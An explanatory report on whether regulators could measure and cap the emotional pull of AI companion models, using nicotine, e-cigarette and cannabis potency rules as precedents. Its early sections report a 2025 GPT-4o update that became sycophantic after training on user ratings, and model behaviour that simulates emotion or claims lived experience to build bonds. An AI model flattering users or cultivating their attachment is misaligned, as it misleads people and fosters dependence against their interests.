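# Measuring and limiting the emotional pull of AI companions: lessons from nicotine and cannabis potency rules

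## What a potency limit is, and what it would have to measure in an AI companion

A potency limit is a legal cap on how strong a product may be while it stays on sale. Potency is the effect a product produces per unit. Lawmakers usually approximate it by the concentration of the active substance, such as the percentage of alcohol in beer, the milligrams of nicotine in a gram of tobacco, or the percentage of THC (the main intoxicating compound) in cannabis. Some people now form strong bonds with conversational AI models, which raises the question of whether regulators could also measure and cap the models' emotional pull.

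In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Reddit users mourned the old model as a friend, a therapist, even a mother. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes one of them: "I lost my only friend overnight." Their grief suggests that some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether people become more or less attached to GPT-5, or by how much. Long habit or the suddenness of the switch might explain the outcry as much as the way GPT-4o talked.

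To settle the matter, researchers would have had to measure both models in the same way on comparable people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes how the company compares versions before release. The company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. These data measure approval and use, but not attachment. A product's name also doesn't reliably identify its version. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by May 2025, all under the same name.

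### Companion models and the people who use them

A companion model is a conversational AI model that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Many legislators use a narrower definition that covers only products marketed as companions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), rejects that distinction as not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and its design features, which do not depend on marketing.

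Usage figures support the wider definition. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products built for companionship.

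People often begin such use without deciding to. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already relied on general-purpose models for emotional support, some of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had first used the models for work, school assignments or planning, and had gradually started confiding in them. One could not remember how this began, and noticed it only when wondering why a conversation with the model had been so upsetting.

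Newer figures for companionship use range from 4% to 33%, depending on whom the pollsters ask and what they count. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 4% reported using them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of US adults who use the internet, but its list of qualifying purposes includes amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Use looks more common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*,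 2026).

The British figure is probably higher than Pew's mainly because Kirk and colleagues asked about three things at once. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may also be keener on AI than most people. Because the pollsters all asked different questions, their results cannot show whether companionship use rose between 2025 and 2026.

### Attachment, emotional pull, liking and wanting

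Attachment is the bond a user feels with the model. Kirk and colleagues used survey questions to measure four signs of it: separation distress (how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended), reliance (whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions), self-disclosure (how comfortable they were sharing personal information) and whether they felt that the AI understood them. Separation distress can be severe. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and loss of sleep.

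Most attachment is milder than that. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about one in fifteen American adults online. OpenAI looked for signs of heightened attachment in actual conversations and found them in a far smaller share, about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users (cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), or 150,000 people for every 100 million users. The two figures are hard to compare, because people who would miss an AI a lot may never say so in their conversations with it.

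Emotional pull is how much attachment a given version of a model causes in a stated group of people under stated conditions of use. It is a property of the model, not of the person who becomes attached. Measuring it therefore requires showing that the model caused the attachment. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI, the AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. A company that compared the users of two models would have the same problem, since different people may choose different models.

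Random assignment removes it. Suppose researchers randomly assign one group to the old model and another to the new one, and after four weeks the groups average 40 and 45 on a 100-point attachment scale. The new model then has five points more pull, give or take sampling error, for people like those in the study who use it the same way. The difference might not be the same for teenagers, or for people who talk to the model for three hours at night.

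A model can score high without people enjoying it more. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson based the distinction partly on experiments with rats. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still made their usual facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar. People usually want what they like, but a person who is dependent on something goes on wanting it as it gives less and less pleasure. A satisfaction rating measures liking, so a regulator worried about dependence would need to measure wanting too, and to measure both more than once, because the gap between them develops over time.

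### How training for approval can raise emotional pull

Emotional pull can rise without anyone intending it. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually tune it on human preferences. Raters choose the answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that these judgements cover a single session. This does little harm when the task is to write code, because the code either runs or doesn't. But when somebody asks about a failing marriage, the answer that pleases tonight is often different from the one that helps over the next year, and the rater sees only the immediate effect.

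Agreement and reassurance tend to please users immediately, so training strengthens them. Long-term effects, such as regret or growing reliance, appear weeks later and may never be recorded. By then, the training process cannot trace them to particular replies. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, because training follows plentiful signals such as momentary approval. Commercial targets for retention and use also favor replies that please immediately.

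Kirk and colleagues make a similar argument about relationship-seeking, which is model behaviour that presents the model as a person and is meant to build a bond with the user, for instance by simulating emotion or claiming lived experience. If such behaviour appeals to people in a first conversation, developers who optimise for first conversations will get more of it. Thirteen researchers at a 2025 workshop run by Cheong and colleagues leaned towards this view, though they were giving informed opinions rather than measurements. They judged visible features such as instant replies to be deliberate, but thought most of the training methods contributed indirectly to emotional reliance.

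A case from April 2025 comes closer to evidence. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training reward. The new version was so sycophantic (it flattered and agreed without good reason) that the company withdrew it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI later said the changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. Because the ratings were only one of several changes, nobody can attribute the whole result to them.

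The episode supports only half of the argument, because flattery alone does not amount to a bond. The other half, that bond-building behaviour increases attachment, needs evidence from controlled trials such as the one Kirk and colleagues ran, in which relationship-seeking models caused more attachment than aloof ones.

### The five parts of a potency standard

A potency standard needs a quantity, a repeatable test, evidence linking the quantity to harm, a threshold, and enforcement. Alcohol by volume, the percentage printed on a beer can, has all five.

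Alcohol by volume is the number of millilitres of pure ethanol in 100 millilitres of a drink at 20°C. To measure it, a laboratory distils a sample of known volume to separate the alcohol from sugars and other solids, adds water to bring the distillate back to the original volume, and weighs it. Ethanol is less dense than water, so the density of the mixture gives the percentage. Two competent laboratories testing cans from the same batch will get nearly the same result, so European labelling rules can require the label on ordinary-strength beer to be accurate to within half a percentage point.

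Alcohol strength affects harm by changing the dose in each drink. A half-litre can of beer at 3.5% holds about 14 grams of ethanol, and the same can at 7% holds about 28. Researchers have spent decades relating grams drunk to blood alcohol, car crashes and liver disease. Sweden sets a threshold at 3.5%. Grocery shops may sell beer up to that strength, and a state-owned chain sells nearly all stronger drink. Local authorities inspect the shops and can stop those that break the rule from selling beer.

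A standard for companion models would need a counterpart to each of these. The quantity measured might be emotional pull itself or something easier to observe that predicts it, and different teams running the test would have to get the same result. Linking that quantity to harm is harder. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or that erodes a person's autonomy, and separately for signs of harm. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%. The second figure may be too low, because a transcript shows only the harm that a user happens to mention. Even so, a regulator who treated every sign of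 reliance as harm would often be wrong. JCOTS similarly found little evidence so far in the wider literature for a general causal link between particular design features and emotional harm across a population.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that intensity alone can set a threshold. When people use AI to make decisions, overreliance is fairly easy to define: the person accepts a wrong answer. Emotional support has no wrong answer of that kind, so to set a ceiling on intensity, someone would have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. They prefer to look at the nature of the reliance.

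This is a serious difficulty, though perhaps less specific to AI than it sounds. No biological threshold separates 3.5% alcohol from 3.6% either, so the Swedish parliament had to pick a number. It could choose sensibly because it knew roughly what an extra gram of ethanol does, whereas nobody yet knows how an extra five points on an attachment scale affects a person's life.

A potency limit would be harder to enforce for an AI companion than for beer. An inspector can keep a can of beer and test it again next year, but a companion model usually sits on its maker's servers, and the maker can change it overnight.

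### Three things a limit could target

Alcohol laws limit different things. The 3.5% ceiling limits the strength of the drink, the drink-driving limit applies to the driver's impairment, as measured by blood alcohol, and closing time limits how much people consume. The amount of alcohol people consume depends on the size of their drinks as well as the strength. A British pint of 3.5% beer contains about 20 millilitres of ethanol, twice as much as a 25-millilitre measure of 40% spirits.

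A limit on companion models could likewise target the model's behaviour, its effect on people, or the amount of use. Makers control behaviour most directly, and anyone with access to the model can test it without recruiting volunteers. JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features. But behaviour is only a proxy for the effect, and the same behaviour may affect different populations differently. In the Gallup survey, almost half of the young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of young Poles. Different products or different expectations could explain some of that gap, and a behavioural score would miss any part that comes from expectations.

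Emotional pull is the effect itself, and it is closer to what worries people. Measuring it takes human participants and several weeks.

The amount of use is the easiest of the three to count, and it tracks dependence. A four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Because participants chose their own hours, loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse, so this result is weak grounds for limiting hours instead of changing the model. A time cap would also treat an evening of spreadsheet work like an evening of confiding in the chatbot, which matters because most companionship happens on general-purpose assistants. And it would restrict people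 like those Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, several of whom had turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a therapist.

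## Nicotine: limiting what is in a cigarette

Smokers take in only a small part of the nicotine in a cigarette, and how much depends on how they smoke. By contrast, most people who open a can of beer drink nearly all the alcohol in it. For decades, differences in how people smoke made the official American test of a cigarette's strength unreliable.

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, proposed a limit of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, meant to avoid the problem. The 100 leading brands of 2017 averaged 17.2 milligrams per gram, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), so a typical cigarette would lose about 96% of its nicotine.

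Under the cap, cigarettes would still produce the tar and gases that cause most smoking-related disease, because these come from burning tobacco. The FDA reasons that people inhale smoke for decades because they are dependent on nicotine, so a cigarette with too little nicotine to sustain dependence would eventually do less harm. In that respect, nicotine is a closer precedent than alcohol for a cap on emotional pull.

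### The smoking machine and the "light" cigarette

A cigarette's nicotine content is the amount in its tobacco, while its yield is the amount that comes out in the smoke during a test. American regulators measured yield first. From 1967, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, rated cigarettes with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. A filter pad caught the particles in the smoke, and chemists measured the tar and nicotine on it.

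The results were reproducible, but manufacturers found ways to lower them without taking nicotine out of the tobacco. They made cigarettes burn faster, so that the machine took fewer puffs, or shortened the column of tobacco. They also put tiny ventilation holes in the filter to dilute the smoke with air. If half of each puff is air from the holes, the machine's 35-millilitre puff holds only 17.5 millilitres of smoke, and the measured yield falls by roughly half. A smoker can undo this by taking a puff twice as large or by covering the holes. The FDA notes that manufacturers generally placed the holes where the machine left them open but a smoker's lips or fingers easily covered them.

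Compensation means using a weaker product more, or more intensely, to recover the original effect. Smokers of low-yield cigarettes puffed harder and more often, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes, often without noticing. Many took in about as much nicotine as from an ordinary brand. Companies still sold these cigarettes as "light" or "mild", and the FDA concludes that they did not benefit public health. They may have done harm. A literature review found strong evidence that their ventilated filters contributed to a rise in adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer.

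A tougher machine test could fix part of this. The Canadian Intense method takes 55-millilitre puffs twice a minute, with the filter's ventilation holes blocked. But it smokes every cigarette the same way, whereas a smoker adjusts to the cigarette. The FTC withdrew its support for the old test in 2008, and the Tobacco Control Act of 2009 stopped companies from using words such as "light" without the FDA's permission. The European Union still caps the machine-measured yield of a cigarette at 1 milligram of nicotine.

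Limiting content works differently, because a smoker cannot inhale more nicotine than the cigarette contains. A typical cigarette has about 0.7 grams of tobacco, which at 17.2 milligrams of nicotine per gram comes to about 12 milligrams. The smoker absorbs only about 1 milligram of that and can get more by puffing harder. Under the proposed cap, the whole cigarette would contain about half a milligram, so even a smoker who absorbed all of it would get half the usual dose.

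Smoking more cigarettes would not help much either. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that supports the cap, estimates in *Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes Will Reduce Addiction and Save Lives* (2026) that a smoker would need 100 or more reduced-nicotine cigarettes a day to replace ten ordinary ones.

### What the proposal covers and where 0.70 came from

The limit would apply to cigarettes, rolling tobacco, pipe tobacco and most cigars. The FDA included more than cigarettes because it expected many smokers to switch to other products they could burn and inhale. It left out premium cigars, and it left out waterpipe tobacco because it expected few smokers to replace a five-minute cigarette with an hour-long waterpipe session. E-cigarettes, smokeless tobacco and devices that heat tobacco without burning it are also exempt. The FDA wants people who cannot give up nicotine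 to switch to these products, which expose them to far fewer of the toxic substances in smoke.

Manufacturers would have to test samples from every batch before selling it, using a laboratory method they had shown to be reliable. Laboratories usually extract the nicotine from ground tobacco with a solvent and measure it by gas chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a mixture. A manufacturer would hold back any batch over the limit and keep the test records for inspectors. A code on the product would let the FDA trace a pack to its batch. The rule would take effect two years after the FDA published a final version.

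The threshold goes back to a 1994 proposal by Neal Benowitz and Jack Henningfield. They looked at "chippers", people who smoke five or fewer cigarettes a day, can go for days without one and have few or no withdrawal symptoms. From the amount of nicotine chippers take in, they estimated that a cigarette containing about 0.5 milligrams would be too weak to addict most young people. At 0.7 grams of tobacco per cigarette, that is about 0.7 milligrams per gram.

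This was a rough inference. Chippers smoke ordinary cigarettes, and they may stay free of dependence because of some trait of their own rather than their low nicotine intake. The number needed support from experiments in which researchers varied the nicotine in cigarettes and observed how smokers behaved.

Most of those experiments used research cigarettes with a nominal 0.4 milligrams per gram. But 22nd Century Group, the company that grew the genetically engineered tobacco for them, reported an average of 0.6 over nine years of sampling, with a range from 0.4 to 0.7. The FDA set its limit at 0.7, the top of that range, partly to allow for differences between growing seasons and between laboratory tests. The agency says questions remain about the exact level at which particular people become addicted, and it does not claim that nobody becomes addicted below 0.7.

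### The 2015 trial

The main evidence on how smokers respond to different amounts of nicotine comes from *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes* (Donny, Denlinger and colleagues, 2015). The trial enrolled 840 adults at ten US sites who smoked at least five cigarettes a day and had no plans to quit in the next month. For six weeks, each received free cigarettes of one randomly assigned type. One group kept its usual brand. Five groups smoked research cigarettes containing 15.8 (close to a commercial brand), 5.2, 2.4, 1.3 or 0.4 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco. A seventh group smoked cigarettes with 0.4 milligrams per gram and more tar.

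Neither the participants nor the staff knew which research cigarette anyone was smoking. An automated telephone system called the participants every day to ask how many cigarettes they had smoked, including any from outside the study. In all, 780 people completed the six weeks.

| Nicotine per gram of tobacco | Cigarettes per day in week 6 | Significantly fewer than at 15.8 mg? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual brand | 22.2 | no |
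| 15.8 mg | 21.3 | comparison group |
| 5.2 mg | 20.8 | no |
| 2.4 mg | 16.5 | yes |
| 1.3 mg | 16.3 | yes |
| 0.4 mg | 14.9 | yes |

The dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the dose, is far from a straight line here. Cutting nicotine by two thirds, to 5.2 milligrams, barely changed the number of cigarettes smoked. Cutting it to 2.4 milligrams reduced smoking by nearly a quarter, and cutting it to 0.4 reduced smoking slightly more. A regulator who had ordered a moderate cut, assuming that any reduction would help, might have achieved very little.

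The 30% gap between the top and bottom doses is a difference between groups, not a 30% drop from what participants smoked before the trial. They had averaged 15.6 cigarettes a day. Those given 0.4-milligram cigarettes ended up smoking about that many, while those given normal cigarettes smoked considerably more. Donny and colleagues think the free supply probably increased everyone's smoking. The comparison between groups is still fair because all of them got free cigarettes.

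Dependence fell as well, though the result varied with the questionnaire. Scores on the Fagerström test, which includes questions such as how soon after waking a person smokes, were lower in the groups at 2.4 milligrams and below. Only the 0.4-milligram group with ordinary tar differed from the 15.8-milligram group on a longer questionnaire about motives for smoking. People on the weaker cigarettes also had less craving when they went a day without smoking.

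Thirty days after the trial ended, Donny and colleagues reached 81% of the participants by telephone. Of those who had smoked 0.4-milligram cigarettes, 34.7% reported trying to quit, compared with 17% of those who had smoked the 15.8-milligram ones. The difference is large for people who had said they weren't planning to quit. However, no group differed significantly from the people who had kept smoking their usual brand, and attempts to quit often fail.

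The evidence on compensation was mostly reassuring. In the laboratory, people on 0.4-milligram cigarettes inhaled less smoke per cigarette. But carbon monoxide in the breath, a sign of how much smoke someone has inhaled recently, did not fall along with the number of cigarettes they smoked. Some people may have been smoking each cigarette harder. Timing could also explain this, because carbon monoxide leaves the body within hours and all the groups had smoked about equally recently when tested.

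Between 73% and 81% of participants on reduced-nicotine cigarettes cheated by smoking at least one cigarette of another kind, compared with 57% of those on the 15.8-milligram cigarettes. Donny and colleagues think this cheating probably hid part of the effect. It also gives some idea of what smokers would do under a national cap if ordinary cigarettes remained easy to buy illegally.

### Who took part, and what other trials found

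Critics have objected that the participants were less dependent than average smokers, which would make the switch look easier than it is. The baseline figures give this limited support. Participants smoked slightly more than the average American daily smoker of the time, who smoked about 14 cigarettes a day, and they scored 5.1 out of 10 on the Fagerström test. A more worrying problem is that Donny and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious or unstable psychiatric or medical condition, because people with mental illness are among the heaviest smokers. Later trials recruited some of the people missing from this one, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that very low nicotine cigarettes also reduced smoking among people with mental health conditions and people on low incomes.

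Regulators also had to decide whether to cut nicotine at once or in steps. In a 2018 trial, smokers who switched immediately to 0.4-milligram cigarettes smoked less, were less dependent and had less carbon monoxide in their breath than those who reduced their nicotine gradually. A gradual cut probably keeps smokers too long at levels where they can still compensate. The FDA therefore proposed a single step.

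A trial in New Zealand tested very low nicotine cigarettes as an aid to quitting. Researchers divided 1,410 callers to a quitline into two groups. Both received counselling and nicotine patches or similar products, and one also received the cigarettes. Six months later, 23% of that group had stayed off cigarettes continuously, compared with 15% of the other.

Results for people who don't want to quit are weaker. The FDA concludes from its review that very low nicotine cigarettes led such people to make more attempts to quit but did not raise the number who succeeded. In an 18-week study, those given the cigarettes had more cigarette-free days, but six months later quit rates did not differ significantly between the groups. In a 2025 comment expressing "fervent support" for the cap, the American Association for Cancer Research says trials have consistently shown reductions in smoking-related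 behaviours. That is roughly right for the number of cigarettes smoked, but it would overstate the evidence if applied to quitting.

The FDA replies that participants could go back to ordinary cigarettes, which a cap would take off the legal market. Two small studies came closer to the conditions under a cap by housing smokers where they could get only the cigarettes provided. In one, people given very low nicotine cigarettes smoked fewer over 11 days than people given normal ones. In the other, which used four-night hotel stays, the numbers did not differ significantly. Neither study showed signs of compensation, but both were too short to show what people would do over years.

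The FDA's forecasts go much further than any trial. Its model predicts that 12.9 million more people would quit cigarettes within a year of the rule taking effect, many of them by switching to other nicotine products, and that by 2100 the cap would have kept 48 million young people from taking up regular smoking. Some of the model's inputs come from panels of experts whom the FDA consulted in 2015 and 2018, because it would be unethical to run a trial that gave cigarettes to teenagers who don't smoke to see how many became addicted.

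### The ban on zero, and the state of the proposal

The Tobacco Control Act allows the FDA to lower nicotine but forbids it to require zero. Cigarette makers argue that the proposed cap of 0.70 amounts to zero in practice. Lynn Kozlowski, a tobacco researcher quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025), expects "a lot of legal fights about what zero means", and asks whether a cigarette too weak to satisfy a smoker still counts as containing nicotine. Mitch Zeller, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre, thinks the agency is clearly within the law. Zeller has the better case on the law's plain wording, because a laboratory can measure half a milligram. But stronger evidence that the cap would end addiction would also strengthen the companies' argument that it effectively bans the product.

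Companies also question whether they could comply. ITG Brands, a large manufacturer, told the FDA that the change would take at least eight to twelve years. The FDA has already authorised one very low nicotine brand, VLN, made by 22nd Century Group, so such cigarettes can be made. It is less certain whether farmers could grow enough of the tobacco for a whole country within two years.

The FDA introduced the proposal in 2018, dropped it in 2019 and revived it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* (2025). Fortune (2019) reported that shares in the maker of Marlboro rose by about 3% when the plan disappeared from the federal list of planned regulations in 2019. In September 2025 the Trump administration left the new version off the same list, after the FDA had received nearly 5,000 comments.

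As of late 2026, the FDA appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposed nicotine cap. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids still called it a proposed rule in April 2026. Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*, which covers a later agenda, discusses a planned tobacco rule on detaining unauthorised products but does not mention the cap.

No other country has such a limit in force. New Zealand passed a limit of 0.8 milligrams per gram but repealed it in 2024, before it took effect. The case for a limit therefore rests on a good physical argument and decent trials, but nobody has yet tested one on a whole population.

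### The European limit on e-cigarette liquid

The European Union's 2014 tobacco directive caps nicotine in e-cigarette liquid at 20 milligrams per millilitre. Lawmakers chose that concentration so that an e-cigarette would deliver about as much nicotine as an ordinary cigarette in the time it takes to smoke one. The directive also limits tanks to 2 millilitres and refill bottles to 10.

This looks like the American proposal, since both limit the amount of nicotine in a given amount of product. But a cigarette burns out after a dozen puffs or so, whereas someone with an e-cigarette can go on puffing. A full 2-millilitre tank at the legal maximum holds 40 milligrams of nicotine, roughly twice what a smoker absorbs from a pack of twenty. The European limit makes each drop weaker without setting any practical ceiling on the dose. (Limits on the percentage of THC in cannabis raise a similar difficulty.)

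Device power creates a further problem, because the nicotine in a puff depends on both the strength of the liquid and how much of it the device vaporises. For example, a weak device that vaporises 0.003 millilitres per puff would release 0.06 milligrams of nicotine from a liquid of 20 milligrams per millilitre. A powerful device that vaporises four times as much would release 0.072 milligrams from a liquid of only 6 milligrams per millilitre. An inspector who tested only the liquids would wrongly conclude that the weak device delivers more nicotine per puff.

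Manufacturers can exploit this. Juul, an American e-cigarette brand, entered Europe with weaker liquid than it sold at home, then changed the wick in its pods. German researchers found that the new pods produced more vapour, and so more nicotine per puff, though the liquid was no stronger.

Users also adjust to weaker liquids. When British researchers gave experienced e-cigarette users a 6-milligram liquid in place of an 18-milligram one, the users took longer and more frequent puffs and used more liquid, which made up part of the difference. Some scientists therefore prefer to regulate the rate at which nicotine leaves the mouthpiece, in milligrams per second. This accounts for the device as well as the liquid, but it requires a puffing machine again, and users could still take as many puffs as they like.

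### How US law treats a new version

A cap on nicotine content would restrict only one kind of change. US law also requires the FDA to review new tobacco products before they go on sale. A product counts as new if it was not on the US market on 15 February 2007, or if its maker has altered it since then, even if only by changing the filter, an ingredient or the amount of nicotine. Every cigarette reformulated to meet the 0.70 limit would therefore need its own review, and the FDA was already considering how to handle the surge in applications.

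The more demanding route is a premarket tobacco product application. The company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The standard covers the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco, so a flavoured e-cigarette that helps some smokers quit can fail if it is likely to attract too many teenagers.

The easier route, substantial equivalence, requires the company to compare the new version with an earlier product, called the predicate. The predicate must either have been on sale on the 2007 date or have passed the same comparison since. The new version qualifies if it has the same characteristics as the predicate, or if the differences don't raise different questions of public health. The company does not have to show that its product is safe, and a cigarette can qualify by being no worse than an earlier one that is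 also deadly. Because a version that passes can become the predicate for the next one, small changes might add up over several generations. The FDA can guard against this by looking back to the original product.

Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States in early 2007, so their makers have no predicate to cite and must use the harder route. Each combination of flavour and strength can count as a separate product. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US appeals court overturned FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products. The court ruled that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" on them.

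In a case about nicotine pouches, a Florida federal court found that the FDA had probably acted illegally in another way, by imposing costly testing requirements without analysing their effect on small businesses (Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*). Both objections concerned how the FDA had set its requirements, not whether it may review new products. This suggests that a regulator who wants to judge versions against a standard should estimate the standard's cost before openly adopting it.

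Delay has caused at least as much trouble. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a premarket application, but Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a backlog so large that the agency routinely misses the deadline. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds have gone to court over the delays, complaining that their products wait for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market.

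In May 2026 the FDA tried to relieve the pressure with new enforcement guidance, which surprised senior officials in its own tobacco centre (Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026)). The guidance allows companies to sell e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches without authorisation, and without risk of enforcement, as long as an eligible application is pending. Health groups sued, arguing that the change unlawfully lets potentially thousands of products stay on the market indefinitely (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA* (2026)). If they are right about the effect, a slow review now prolongs a product's unauthorised sale instead of delaying its release.

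On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its rules for premarket applications, citing the illicit market and the pace at which companies introduce new products. Meanwhile, it will keep reviewing applications under the existing law. According to Filter, most of the nicotine vapes that Americans use have never received FDA authorisation.

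## Cannabis: limiting THC by percentage, by serving and by tax

The average THC content of cannabis that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized rose from roughly 4% in 1995 to 16% in 2022, according to the Drug Policy Alliance's *High-THC Marijuana* (2026). These figures are the closest precedent for tracking whether the emotional pull of companion models grows from version to version, because they come from one measurement repeated for decades on a changing product.

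### Tracking THC since 1995

The DEA sends samples of seized cannabis to a laboratory at the University of Mississippi, which has analysed them for the federal government since the 1970s. Its chemists use gas chromatography, as laboratories do for nicotine. A living plant holds most of its THC as an acid that does not intoxicate. Heat turns the acid into THC, both in the instrument and in a lit joint, so the test measures the total THC that a smoker could in principle release.

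The average depends on which kinds of cannabis the police seize. When Mahmoud ElSohly and colleagues at the Mississippi laboratory reviewed the figures in 2016, they pointed to a shift from ordinary marijuana to sinsemilla, the seedless and much stronger flower of unpollinated female plants. Such a shift can raise the average even if no plant gets stronger. Suppose ordinary marijuana always contains 4% THC and sinsemilla always contains 12%. If sinsemilla goes from a tenth of seizures to half, the average rises from 4.8% to 8%. Similarly, if a regulator averaged the emotional pull of all companion models in use, the average could change when users switched models, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

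Figures for legal shops come mostly from labels. A 2020 analysis of shops' online listings put the average advertised THC at 19.3% in medical programmes and 21.5% in recreational ones. The analysis is cited by the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for legal and regulated cannabis. Labels often overstate THC, so the jump from the DEA series to these averages is not reliable evidence that potency rose.

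The DEA average also misses the strongest products. Manufacturers extract THC from the plant to make waxes, oils and brittle sheets called shatter. These concentrates can exceed 80% THC, according to The Lens' *High-potency cannabis fuels state debates over psychosis and addiction risks*.

### Percentage caps

A percentage cap bars shops from selling a product if THC makes up more than a set share of its weight. Vermont caps flower at 30% and concentrates at 60%, with an exception for medical sales. Connecticut caps flower at 35%. Quebec, where a state-owned company runs the legal shops, limits both flower and concentrates to 30%. The Lens counts eight US states with potency caps on at least some products.

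Connecticut measures THC as a share of dry weight, because water in the flower would otherwise lower the percentage. A gram of flower that contains 0.3 grams of THC and 0.1 grams of water is 30% THC as sold, but 33% by dry weight. Two states could therefore set the same percentage limit but permit different products if only one of them measures by dry weight.

A percentage also leaves out how much of the product a person uses. The dose of THC is the weight of the product used, in milligrams, multiplied by its THC percentage. The amounts below are illustrative.

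| Product | Weight | THC by weight | THC in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small joint | 0.3 g | 20% | 60 mg |
| Large joint | 1 g | 20% | 200 mg |
| One portion of concentrate | 0.05 g | 80% | 40 mg |
| Chocolate bar | 50 g | 0.2% | 100 mg |

The law treats the two joints as equally strong, although one contains more than three times as much THC as the other. The concentrate would exceed Vermont's cap, even though the portion contains less THC than either joint. The chocolate bar would pass any percentage cap in force, but someone new to cannabis who ate all of it would probably feel very unwell that night.

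American hemp law shows how manufacturers can stay within a percentage limit and still sell intoxicating products. From 2018, federal law treated cannabis as legal hemp if it contained no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the usual form of the compound. That is very little in a dried plant, but a 50-gram packet of gummies at 0.3% contains 150 milligrams. The limit also didn't cover similar compounds such as delta-8 THC, which are intoxicating too. In November 2025 Congress voted to apply the limit to total THC from November 2026, and to restrict cannabinoid products sold as hemp to 0.4 milligrams per container.

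Georgia has also moved from limiting THC by percentage to limiting it by amount. In May 2026 its governor signed a law that ends a 5% cap on THC in medical cannabis and lets each registered patient possess up to 12,000 milligrams of THC.

### Serving limits and the standard THC unit

Most legislators directly limit the milligrams of THC in food and drink. Connecticut allows up to 5 milligrams in a serving of an edible. A 2026 bill lets the measured amount vary by 10% either way to allow for laboratory error, according to *An Act Concerning Cannabis, Hemp and Infused Beverage Regulation* (2026), an analysis by the state legislature's research office (OLR). Vermont allows up to 100 milligrams in a package.

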